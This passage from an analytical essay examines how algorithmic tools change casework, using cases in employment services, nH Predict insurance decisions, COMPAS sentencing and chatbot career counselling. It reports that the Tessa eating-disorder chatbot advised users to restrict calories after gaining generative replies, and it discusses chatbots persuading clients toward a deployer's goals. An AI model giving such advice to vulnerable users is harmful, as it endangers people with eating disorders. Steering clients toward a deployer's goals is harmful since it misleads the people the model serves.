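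Caseworkers very rarely changed a profile, even though many job centres were dissatisfied with the system. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Nearly half of the caseworkers (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it.

Lack of time was one reason Polish caseworkers accepted the system's profiles. In 2014 each caseworker responsible for this work had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 more than two-thirds took four minutes or less. Caseworkers could accept a profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, and they saw a warning that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff lacked the time to think decisions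 through and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The Polish figures can't separate the effect of having to type a justification from the effect of the workload, but they are consistent with the concern that requiring reasons only when staff disagree will discourage them from disagreeing.

But the 0.58% also doesn't capture much of what caseworkers decided. They asked clients open questions and then ticked one of the prepared answers, which the client never saw. The question about what made it hard to find work had 22 possible answers, and homelessness was not among them. One caseworker described ticking "too much competition" for a homeless client if the main problem was the lack of an address, or poor job-search and self-presentation skills if it was hygiene. Others asked about health or motivation until they found something on the list. Another approach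 was to make sure a homeless client ended up in the third profile whatever the scoring produced. Caseworkers also skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer.

Choices like these could change the score, and a caseworker who then accepted the profile was counted in the statistics as having followed the software. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a study of the same system, found that staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to override it and sometimes worked around it instead. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's result was effectively final in many offices, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment, and some staff adjusted it to suit the client.

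The hidden decisions could still be bad ones. With about fifteen seconds for each question, a caseworker might well tick the wrong answer, and the client couldn't see the profile, correct it or appeal against it. An open override would at least have left a record that someone could check. By making overrides awkward, the ministry probably led caseworkers to exercise some of their judgement where nobody could inspect it.

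### Where the tool had little chance to matter

Austria's employment service developed a similar system. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes how its model sorts clients into those likely to find a job within half a year, those with poor prospects over the next two years, and those in between. Each group gets different support. The developers meant the system to assist caseworkers, but the Austrian Data Protection Authority still blocked the national rollout after testing, according to *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), a policy brief from the EU-funded HECAT project. Austria therefore has no record of national use to compare with Poland's override rate.

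In an earlier Swiss trial, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner gave some employment caseworkers a statistical tool for choosing programmes and compared their clients with those of caseworkers who didn't have it. According to Rambjer, caseworkers followed the recommendations so rarely that the trial found no significant difference in employment. The trial therefore can't show whether the recommendations were good or whether the caseworkers were right to ignore them. It does show that a government can introduce a decision-support tool and get no measurable effect because staff carry on as before.

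In the two Swiss trials, placement officers almost always followed the recommendations, while employment caseworkers seldom did. The most likely explanation is that employment caseworkers usually talk to their clients and have their own ideas about which course would suit them, whereas the placement officers were choosing between cantons with very little information. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the tools were also more than a decade apart.

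Overruling software seems to have made results worse in Sweden, but it doesn't always. Rambjer cites Grimon and Mills's *Better together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, as a case where people and an algorithm working together improved outcomes. Such results are better evidence of whether a tool is helping than how often staff agree with it.

### What an adherence rate can show

In Sweden, caseworkers followed about 86.5% of recommendations, but this rate doesn't show how much they relied on the software. The software recommended independent search for 91% of clients, so a caseworker who ignored it and told everyone to search alone would have matched its recommendations 91% of the time.

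The average also hides a large difference between the two kinds of advice. Caseworkers departed from 9% of the recommendations to search alone but from 54% of the recommendations of a programme. The second figure may be too high, because Rambjer counted most clients who hadn't started a programme within three months as searching alone, and some of them may have found a job first. Even so, a service that published only the 86.5% agreement rate would not show how often its staff departed from recommendations of a programme. It ought to publish a separate rate for each kind of recommendation, along with the rate that someone ignoring the tool would achieve.

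Counsellors can also follow a tool equally often but be influenced by it to different degrees. Suppose two counsellors each follow the tool for 95 clients out of 100. The first had already reached the same conclusion for 90 of them and changed her mind about five. The second had no opinion before seeing the list. The tool determined five of the first counsellor's decisions and all 95 of the second's. To tell the two apart, the service has to know what they would have done without the tool. Asking counsellors to write down their own view before they see the list would give some idea, provided they took the question seriously.

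GeoMatch's random half gives much better evidence that the software or the random draw, rather than the officer, determined where most refugees went. Officers would seldom have picked a randomly drawn canton unprompted, so 97% adherence in that half shows that the recommendation on the screen determined nearly everyone's placement. Adherence to GeoMatch's own recommendations couldn't have shown this by itself, because a good officer might often have chosen the same canton as a good recommendation.

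The high rate of agreement still doesn't show whether the officers were careless. Testing that would require giving people recommendations they had enough information to recognise as wrong and seeing whether they accepted them. The Swiss officers mostly lacked that information, while the Polish caseworkers often had it but had only four minutes, saw a warning on the screen and had to worry about a supervisor. Although both groups agreed with their software nearly all the time, they would need different remedies, and telling either group to be more vigilant would probably achieve very little.

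Caseworkers sometimes disagree with a recommendation without overriding it. Swedish caseworkers could correct a client's details and run the software again, and 5% of the new profilings at first meetings changed the recommendation. If Marta's counsellor enters the lifting restriction and accepts the new list, a simple log will record her as agreeing with the tool. A developer who wants to encourage corrections should therefore count them separately.

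Rules can also affect adherence rates. In 2022, Swedish caseworkers needed a committee's approval to place someone in job search assistance against the software's recommendation, and the service strongly advised them not to reject a recommendation for job search assistance. If a service drops such a rule, its adherence rate may fall the next month even though the software and the staff's opinion of it haven't changed.

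A low adherence rate isn't good evidence that professionals are adding useful judgment, either. A counsellor may reject half the suggestions because she knows her clients very well or because she dislikes computers. The most successful Swedish caseworkers overrode recommendations less often than the others, and the Swiss caseworkers who ignored their tool did not get better results.

A service could learn more by hiding the recommendation for a random selection of clients. If caseworkers made much the same decisions with and without it, the tool would have little influence, however high the adherence rate. If the decisions differed, the service could follow both groups of clients to see which did better. Sweden's employment service has already done something similar to evaluate its job search assistance. It randomised the recommendation for clients whose scores were close to a cutoff. Because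 the software rated these clients nearly the same, the records could also show how often caseworkers decide differently when only the recommendation changes.

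## How employers and vendors change a tool's role after adoption

An experiment that hides a tool's recommendation for some clients measures the tool's influence under one set of working conditions, and the employer can change those conditions a month later. The employer can cut staff, give each counsellor more clients, set targets tied to the tool's output, or use the tool for decisions the developer never had in mind. The vendor that supplies or runs the software can also change what it does. Any of these changes can turn a supporting tool into a substitute for professionals, even if nobody announces a plan to replace them. The same can happen more slowly if the professionals lose their skills.

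### One tool, three staffing plans

Suppose an employment service has 30 counsellors who each hold 30 one-hour sessions a week. It buys a recommender that takes over the search for occupations and cuts the work in each session to 40 minutes. This frees 300 hours a week, and the employer decides how to use them.

| | Before the tool | Keep the hour | See more clients | Cut posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
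| Counsellors | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Minutes per session | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Sessions per week | 900 | 900 | 1,350 | 900 |
| Sessions per counsellor | 30 | 30 | 45 | 45 |

If the service keeps appointments at an hour, Marta's counsellor gains twenty minutes in which the garage invoices might come up. If it sees more clients instead, another 450 people a week get an appointment. If it cuts posts, it spends a third less on counsellors. The developer's design, including any on-screen statement that the tool supports counsellors, is the same in all three cases.

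A counsellor who keeps her job sees 45 people a week for 40 minutes each, whether the service takes on more clients or cuts posts. She may still use the tool to improve her own work. A survey of the 20 remaining counsellors could therefore find that the tool augments their work, even though it has also replaced ten of their colleagues.

Twenty counsellors would probably be too few, because the calculation counts only time spent in sessions. Suppose each client also needs 15 minutes of phone calls and follow-up that the tool doesn't shorten. Thirty clients used to take a counsellor 37.5 hours a week, and 45 clients would take more than 41, even with shorter sessions. The service would need 22 counsellors to keep the old working week. If it employs 20, they have to save time, and questioning the tool's list is one of the easiest things to skip.

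Cutting posts is also hard to reverse. If the 20 counsellors went back to one-hour sessions, 300 of the 900 weekly clients would have no appointment. A service that discovered a serious fault in the recommender might have to keep using it anyway.

The employer can still have a good argument for shorter sessions. If 1,350 people a week want an appointment and the service can see only 900, the queue grows by 450 a week. After ten weeks, someone who joins it has to wait five weeks with no help, when they could have had 40 minutes with a counsellor sooner. Keeping hour-long sessions therefore favours the clients who already have appointments. Cutting posts is harder to defend on these grounds because it does not shorten the queue, though the savings could pay for training courses.

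### Tessa and the eating-disorder helpline

The American charity NEDA, the National Eating Disorders Association, faced a real queue. It had run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Five or six paid staff and two supervisors ran it with between 90 and 165 volunteers, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*

NEDA also had a chatbot, Tessa, which it had funded for a different purpose. Only about one in five people with an eating disorder gets formal treatment. In 2018, NEDA funded a team led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University in St. Louis to find ways for technology to help the rest. The team built a course on body image that lasted several weeks and drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, and Tessa led users through it with prewritten replies. In a small study, college students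 who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than a control group, and the difference remained after six months.

The scripts also had faults. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and it replied with praise when one described being visibly underweight. The designers published these failures and fixed some of them.

In a call on 31 March 2023, NEDA told the helpline staff that it would lay them off in June. The board chair announced a "transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology", in a recording obtained by KFF Health News and NPR. NEDA emailed volunteers the same day, promising "a moderated, fully automated resource", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

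NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later told VentureBeat it was "simply not true" that the charity had meant Tessa to replace the helpline. In June she said people had confused two separate decisions. Her account is hard to reconcile with the recording and the email. NEDA may have had other reasons to close the helpline, but it presented Tessa to its own staff as what would come next.

The charity had other substantial reasons. Contacts had more than doubled during the pandemic, and more of them involved people in crisis. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take six to eleven days. Managers also said that new duties to report self-harm and child abuse had raised the charity's legal risk and insurance premiums. They argued that volunteers without crisis training shouldn't carry that responsibility, and that people in crisis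 should call 988, the national suicide and crisis line.

The staff agreed that the helpline was under strain and said they were overwhelmed and burned out. But *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that they had notified NEDA of their certified union vote only four days before the call, and that former workers described the closure as blatantly anti-union. NEDA denied any connection, and Thompson said it had been considering closure for three years. The timing is consistent with the workers' account but doesn't rule out NEDA's.

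Volunteers doubted that Tessa could do their work. One had recently exchanged messages with a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and whose parents "didn't believe in eating disorders". Another asked Tessa questions she often got from users and received unrelated links. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who designed Tessa, told NPR that it was not an open-ended tool that could offer a "listening ear" as the helpline perhaps had. Even if it had worked exactly as designed, it would have been a poor substitute for the helpline.

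By then, the software no longer worked as she had designed it. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA for free, had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA and that it would not have approved the change. They could both be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody mentioned this one.

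In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It advised her to restrict her calories and lose weight every week. Maxwell said NEDA officials first called her account a lie in a post, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. A psychologist then got similar advice from Tessa. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, which left people who would have contacted the helpline with neither the helpline nor the chatbot.

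Thompson told VentureBeat that Tessa had gone wrong in only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, during a surge of traffic from people trying to trick it. That is about 25 messages, and diet advice can do serious harm to someone with an eating disorder. She also said NEDA had seen nothing like it among 5,289 earlier users. But in October 2022 NEDA had passed on to Cass a milder complaint that Tessa had told the head of another eating-disorder charity to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said this advice came from the prewritten script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it.

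The designers controlled neither NEDA's staffing decision nor Cass's change to the software. The change also made their study a poor guide to the product, because the students had used a chatbot that couldn't write its own replies. The same could happen to a career recommender. If the vendor of Marta's tool adds a chat window that answers questions about pay or benefits, the employment service's earlier tests won't cover those answers, and the counsellor may not know that clients are reading them.

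### Targets and nH Predict

An employer can also change a tool's role without changing the staff or the software, by measuring staff against the tool's output. Suppose the employment service wants 90% of its clients' plans to include an occupation from the recommender's list. A counsellor who sees 45 clients a week could then write only four plans a week without one. The best idea in Marta's appointment, accounts assistant, wasn't on her list, so choosing it would use up one of those four exceptions.

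The best-documented dispute over such a target concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital, and a discharge date. It does this by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million patients. The company that developed the tool became naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. NaviHealth manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health programme for older people.

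UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid. Knowing roughly when a patient will go home gives staff time to arrange home care or order safety equipment. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, review patients who are already in a facility. They can approve a longer stay but can't refuse one. A coordinator who is unsure refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decides from Medicare's criteria and, the company says, without relying on nH Predict.

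In a series reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, however, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she couldn't dress herself or get to the bathroom alone. According to records, a naviHealth physician had cited the prediction when concluding that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The case dates from 2019 and involved another insurer that used naviHealth, so it doesn't prove how UnitedHealth's own plans worked.

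STAT also found that naviHealth had set an overall target to keep stays within 1% of their predicted length. Employees who didn't follow the predictions closely risked losing their jobs, according to the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the series, *Denied by AI*. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. An overall target would let a long stay offset a short one, but it would still give staff a reason to treat each extra day as a problem.

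A target like this could shape decisions even if every physician ignored the tool. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's case. A physician can refuse further care only after someone refers the case, and coordinators under pressure to match the forecast would probably refer more patients who were about to exceed it. The forecasts would also start to look more accurate than they were, because a patient who leaves when payment stops on the predicted day counts as an accurate prediction, whether or not she was ready to go. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and providers in several states noticed coverage ending on the predicted date.

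Insurers have a reason to question long stays. Ross and Herman write that for decades nursing homes made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes billing for unnecessary care. Many experts think those patients often do better at home. UnitedHealth adds that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. A forecast would be useful for identifying unusually long stays, provided that somebody then examines the patient.

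Denial rates don't show how much the tool contributed. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. But these rates cover requests for advance approval, not decisions to end a stay, and the company was automating several parts of the process at the same time. The report calls the figures troubling whether software or human discretion produced them. It also cites a 2022 presentation in which a coordinator uses nH Predict "to determine optimal" post-hospital placement, which sounds like more than discharge planning.

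Patients and their families sued in November 2023, and a federal judge dismissed most of their claims in 2025. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's policy documents, which say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about care. The plaintiffs argue that members paid for review by these staff and physicians and got nH Predict instead (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

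The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) may lead to better evidence about the target. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents from November 2017 onward on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. The company must also hand over documents on whether nH Predict's makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, but it can withhold the source code.

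Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the plaintiffs based their claim of a 90% error rate for nH Predict on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. By their own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and those patients probably had stronger cases than most, so the figure can't show how often the tool was wrong.

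By the end of September 2026, no court had decided whether nH Predict took the place of physicians. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may move because the *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and required both sides to propose a revised timetable.

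### New decisions for an old score

A deployer can also use a tool for a decision it wasn't built for. A well-known example is COMPAS, which scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its full name, Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, refers to managing offenders, but judges later began to see its scores at sentencing.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes a Wisconsin case in which a court sent a man named Zilly to prison for theft after the COMPAS software rated him a high risk for violent crime. On appeal, his public defender called Tim Brennan, who created COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he hadn't designed the software for sentencing and had "wanted to stay away from the courts", but "gradually softened" on whether they could use it when he saw how many decisions they made. He still disliked the idea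 of COMPAS being the only evidence for a decision. The judge then reduced the sentence.

Brennan's testimony suggests that a developer may go along with a deployer's changes to how a tool is used. He had a clear view of what the score was for, but he watched its use spread and came to accept part of the change. Developers have reasons to do so, since a new use brings customers and may also do some good.

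The Wisconsin Supreme Court later tried to limit the role of COMPAS in sentencing. In a case brought by another defendant, Eric Loomis, it ruled that a court may "consider" the score but not "rely on" it, according to Stanford Politics' *AI Prediction Tools Claim to Alleviate an Overcrowded American Justice System* (2020). The distinction is sensible but hard to check, because a sentencing record, like an adherence rate, doesn't show what the judge would have decided without the score.

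An employment service could extend a career recommender just as easily. It might use the probabilities to decide who gets a training place, much as Austria's planned system would have tied support to its forecasts. It could also require clients to apply for the jobs on the shortlist to keep their benefits. Suggesting "warehouse worker" to Marta does little harm when it only starts a conversation, because she can explain about her back. The same suggestion becomes a serious error if she loses money by refusing it. Tests that showed the list to be useful in conversation wouldn't reveal this problem, because they never measured the harm from a wrong suggestion that the client had to follow.

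### Loss of skill

Professionals can also become less able to work without the tool. *Ontological deskilling* summarises the usual explanation, which is that clinicians hand a task to the software, get fewer chances to practise it and be corrected, and gradually move from doing the work to monitoring it. Trainees may never learn the task.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after, using only ones that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI. They counted how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

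In examinations without AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the tool was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it reflects a real loss of skill, the same doctors, working unassisted, would miss adenomas they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients.

But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so different patients, the time of year or some other change at the centres could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have paid less attention without the highlights they had come to expect, which would be just as bad for patients but easier to correct. The review's search found no other study that directly tested whether doctors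 get worse without AI after using it.

Other papers have given the result more weight. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls it the first real-world documentation of deskilling caused by AI, and suggests that psychologists who use diagnostic aids could lose vigilance in the same way. That is possible, but one before-and-after study can't establish the cause, and spotting a growth on a video is very different from interviewing a patient. *From de-skilling to up-skilling* gives a more hopeful view of experienced physicians, because most medical AI still assists them and can take over paperwork, but it raises the same concern about doctors early in their careers.

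Nobody has run a similar study with career counsellors, and the effect would depend on which tasks the tool takes over. A counsellor who can no longer name thirty occupations from memory has lost little if the recommender is reliable and always available. But if shorter sessions lead her to stop asking about unpaid work, she may lose the habit that led to Marta's accounts job, and a new colleague trained in 40-minute sessions may never develop it.

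Loss of skill can also distort the evidence for the tool. Suppose counsellors suggest a suitable job for 60% of clients on their own and for 70% with the recommender. Two years later, they do so for 50% on their own and still 70% with it. The tool's measured benefit has grown from 10 percentage points to 20, although clients overall get no better suggestions than before. A manager who saw only the new figures would have more reason to keep the software and less reason to keep the counsellors.

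## What happens when clients use the tool without a professional

If an employment service keeps the recommender but lays off its counsellors, its clients will use the software alone. Many people already get career advice from software without going through an employment service. Marta can ask ChatGPT which jobs would suit a former order picker, and she may well treat the answer as career advice even though ChatGPT was not built for that purpose.

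### How clients come to use the tool alone

Sometimes the deployer sends the tool's output straight to clients. In a Danish experiment, people on unemployment benefit saw job recommendations when they logged in to the employment service's website, which they have to do at least once a week. The French employment service has emailed lists of vacancies to job seekers, and a Chilean charity has sent school leavers chatbot messages on WhatsApp.

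Clients can also reach a tool that the developer meant for professionals. A counsellor with a full diary might lend her login to a client who wants to finish a search at home. If the developer offers the model as a download, a programmer can put it on a public website. Shared logins and copied models leave few traces, so it is hard to know how common they are. A disclaimer or an access check may deter some people, but they can still ask a general chatbot.

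Few figures show how often clients use AI tools without a professional. The career counsellor Tillmann Grüneberg surveyed 128 upper secondary school students, and around half had already used AI for career questions, usually ChatGPT, according to Euroguidance's *AI Gives Clients What They Want but Not Always What They Need*. Even if the sample was random, the true share could be about nine percentage points higher or lower, and school students may differ a lot from unemployed adults like Marta. The students mostly asked about facts such as courses, salaries and applications, and less about whether a career would suit them. Grüneberg still thinks AI may be an "invisible third party" in counselling. A client who has already asked ChatGPT may arrive with its answer in mind.

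### Two Chilean trials with different results

A 2003 meta-analysis by Susan Whiston and colleagues found that career programmes without a counsellor were less effective than other formats, and that people who used a computer program did better when a counsellor also helped them. But the studies mostly measured outcomes such as how sure people felt about a career choice, rather than the jobs they later held, and the programs of that time couldn't hold a conversation.

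Two large trials in Chile have since compared chatbots with people. In both, the charity Elige Educar contacted students on WhatsApp before they applied to university and encouraged them to choose a teaching degree, because Chile expected to be short of more than 30,000 qualified teachers. The trials are easy to mix up because they were about the same size and shared some researchers.

| | 2021–22 admissions | 2024–25 admissions |
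| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | Scripted, with no generative AI | Kai, which writes its own replies |
| Students | 40,813 | About 41,000 |
| Effect of the human counsellors on ranking teaching first | Up 1.25 percentage points | Smaller than Kai's, not significant |
| Effect of the chatbot on ranking teaching first | Smaller, not significant | Significant increase among students already interested in teaching |

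*Humans versus Chatbots* (Ajzenman, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) reports the earlier trial. Forty-three tutors from teacher-training courses worked from a script, and the chatbot followed a decision tree with much the same content. Both asked what mattered to the student and replied with a matching argument. They told students who cared about social impact that a teacher can make a difference to as many as 5,000 children over a career, and told those who cared about money that a new law had raised teachers' salaries by 30%.

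Without any contact, about 13% of students ranked a teaching degree first. The tutors raised that share by 1.25 percentage points and probably raised enrolment by a little under one point. The bot's effects were at most half as large and mostly indistinguishable from zero. The researchers chose the simplest kind of bot, which could respond less flexibly than the tutors to individual questions.

Kai had much more freedom. *Can AI Replace Human Counselors at Scale?* (Ajzenman, Del Toro Mijares and colleagues, 2026) found that among students already interested in teaching, Kai significantly raised both the share who ranked a teaching degree first and the proportion of teaching degrees on their lists. The estimated effects of human counsellors were smaller and not statistically significant.

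This doesn't quite show that Kai beat the counsellors. *Humans versus Smartbots* (Ajzenman, 2024), the trial's registration, lists a planned 20,000 students for Kai and only 9,000 for counsellors, so the counsellors needed a larger effect to reach statistical significance. Their weaker result is also puzzling, since tutors from the same charity succeeded three years earlier. The researchers argue that the average quality of counsellors falls as programmes grow, but the earlier tutors contacted 8,161 students, nearly as many. Chance may explain part of the difference.

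Even so, the trial is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can do a counsellor's task without a counsellor. Kai ran on a small OpenAI model that newer models have long surpassed. It could also reach far more people than the charity's human programme, which before 2020 reached only 2,400 of the roughly 40,000 students who had expressed interest.

### Persuasion and good advice

Both trials measured success by whether students came to favour teaching, so it counted as a success even if Kai persuaded someone who would have been happy as an engineer to take a teaching degree. The results show that a chatbot can influence a career choice, but not whether the students will like teaching or be good at it.

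A human counsellor doesn't guarantee impartial advice either, because the tutors had the same goal as the bots. An employment service could use similar methods to fill the jobs it most needs filled. If local care homes were short of staff, a chatbot could find out what Marta cares about and describe care work in those terms, without mentioning the lifting. A counsellor might face the same pressure, but her professional standards would give her a reason to resist it.

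Another Chilean experiment came closer to measuring whether advice was good. *Information Frictions and Application Mistakes* reports that researchers gave university applicants personalised information about degree programmes and their chances of admission. Among students who previously had no place, the probability of getting one rose by 44%, and placement into programmes that students ranked higher rose by 20%. The students got more of what they wanted, although their preferences could still be mistaken.

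Students also used Kai and the counsellors for different things. *From human counselors to AI agents* (Ajzenman, del Toro Mijares and colleagues, 2025), an early analysis of the conversations published by the Inter-American Development Bank, found that 35% of students started a conversation with Kai and 28% with a human counsellor. Those who talked to Kai sent fewer messages, 3.7 on average compared with 5.9. Factual questions made up 62.6% of what students asked Kai and 25.8% of what they asked the counsellors.

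Students typically asked Kai questions such as what teachers earn on average, whereas they might ask a counsellor, "Am I patient enough to teach?" A chatbot can also answer that question, perhaps well, but a student who has only a chatbot may never ask it. The trial's main outcome wouldn't show this loss. The counsellors scored much higher on empathy and motivation, yet this didn't lead more students to choose teaching.

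### Job recommendations by email

Recommending vacancies is more obviously connected to what clients want. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, worked with the French employment service to email job seekers a link to ten vacancies. They began with two algorithms, one ranking vacancies by how well they fitted the person's stated wishes and the other by the person's chances of being hired. The two rankings had little in common. On average, the vacancy with the best hiring prospects came 2,027th in the ranking by fit, and the best-fitting vacancy came 4,403rd in the ranking by hiring prospects.

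A useful list has to balance the two. Bied and colleagues write the value of showing someone a vacancy as:

Γ = p × σ log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here p is the chance that an application succeeds. Δ is how far the job exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile, and that minimum is higher when p is low. σ is the spread of personal tastes that the software can't measure.

Suppose σ is 1 and Marta sees two vacancies. The first has a Δ of 3 and a 2% chance of success, and the second has a Δ of 1 and a 6% chance. Under the model, she has a 95% probability of applying for the first job, which is more attractive, and a 73% probability of applying for the second. But the second is worth more to her, 0.079 compared with 0.061, because she is three times as likely to get it. Software trained only to predict applications would therefore rank the two in the wrong order. In the French data this made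 only a modest difference, and an algorithm that predicted applications came fairly close to the best possible ranking.

The fit-based algorithm used information that Marta's CV leaves out, such as whether she can drive and how far she can travel, so it could have avoided the delivery job without a counsellor. But the formula uses the client's own view of a job without checking it, so Marta's belief that she is no good with computers would lower the value of every office job. A counsellor could ask her why she believes that, and Grüneberg argues that counselling is often valuable because of such uncomfortable questions.

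Very few people found work through the emails. In the first experiment, 18,947 people each saw ten vacancies, and the researchers recorded three hires. In the second, with 30,973 people, the best algorithms roughly doubled applications compared with the fit-based one, but people still applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw. The experiments compared algorithms with each other and had no group without recommendations, so they can't show whether the emails helped.

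A much larger French experiment, reported in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024), did measure employment. It directed job seekers to workplaces that were likely to recruit, using a sample of about 800,000 people and 40,000 workplaces. The rate at which people found short-term jobs rose by 1%, or about 100 more people for every 10,000 who would have found such jobs anyway. Applications to the recommended firms were 2.7 times as effective as applications to the average firm, but the recommendations increased applications to those firms only modestly. A counsellor might have persuaded more people to apply, though the experiment didn't test this.

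Some job seekers need encouragement rather than a list. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, used survey data and administrative records to identify people who were too pessimistic about finding work. In an experiment with 52,465 job seekers, they sent some of them messages encouraging them to search harder and aim for better pay in the occupations they already had in mind. Those who had been searching least became 2.9 percentage points more likely to find work. Among those with low wage demands, the share who took a job paying more than their original minimum rose by 5.3 percentage points.

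People with accurate or favourable beliefs followed recommendations of new occupations, sending 21% more applications to the suggested occupations, but were not measurably more likely to find work. Pessimists largely ignored the suggestions, yet their job prospects improved because they sent more speculative applications to employers. The motivational messages helped even though software, rather than a counsellor, judged from data what was holding a client back, which suggests that counsellors are not the only ones who can make that judgement.

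### When many clients get the same advice

Suppose 20 accounts assistant jobs open in Marta's region. If the recommender suggests them to ten people, all ten could be hired, but if it suggests them to 200, at least 180 will have to look elsewhere. Those people will have spent time that they could have used to apply for jobs in another occupation, where they might have succeeded.

The Danish experiment reported in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) measured this kind of displacement, in which one person's gain comes at another's expense. It covered about 92,000 people on unemployment benefit. Some saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, some saw suggestions for other occupations, and some saw both. The control group saw only general information about the website. The researchers also varied the share of job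 seekers who got advice across regions.

In regions where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, those who got it worked and earned 8.5–9.5% more over the following year than the control group. In regions where more than three-quarters got it, they did no better than the control group. People with similar profiles had received similar suggestions and were competing for the same jobs. Job seekers without advice didn't suffer, and may have gained, because those with advice had moved into different occupations. A pilot with a few hundred clients could therefore show a large benefit that disappears when the service offers the tool to everyone.

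Bringing back the counsellors wouldn't solve this by itself, because clients will still crowd into the same jobs if every counsellor in the region reads from the same list. Counsellors who rely on their own knowledge may spread people out more, but they can't see what their colleagues have suggested. Software could limit how often it recommends each vacancy, and Bied and colleagues describe methods for doing this, although they left competition between job seekers out of their model. With such a limit, some clients would get a list that looks slightly worse for them.

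The Danish results also suggest limiting who gets which advice. Suggestions for new occupations mainly helped people who had been searching where prospects were poor, while vacancy numbers helped more where employers were short of applicants. Altmann and colleagues recommend targeting these groups and limiting the overall scale. That weakens the argument that software should replace counsellors because it can advise everyone at almost no extra cost.

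### What people leave out

Medicine offers the clearest evidence on whether people can get good advice from a chatbot on their own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search.

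When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one only 66–73% of the time, and participants included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and did about as well at choosing what to do.

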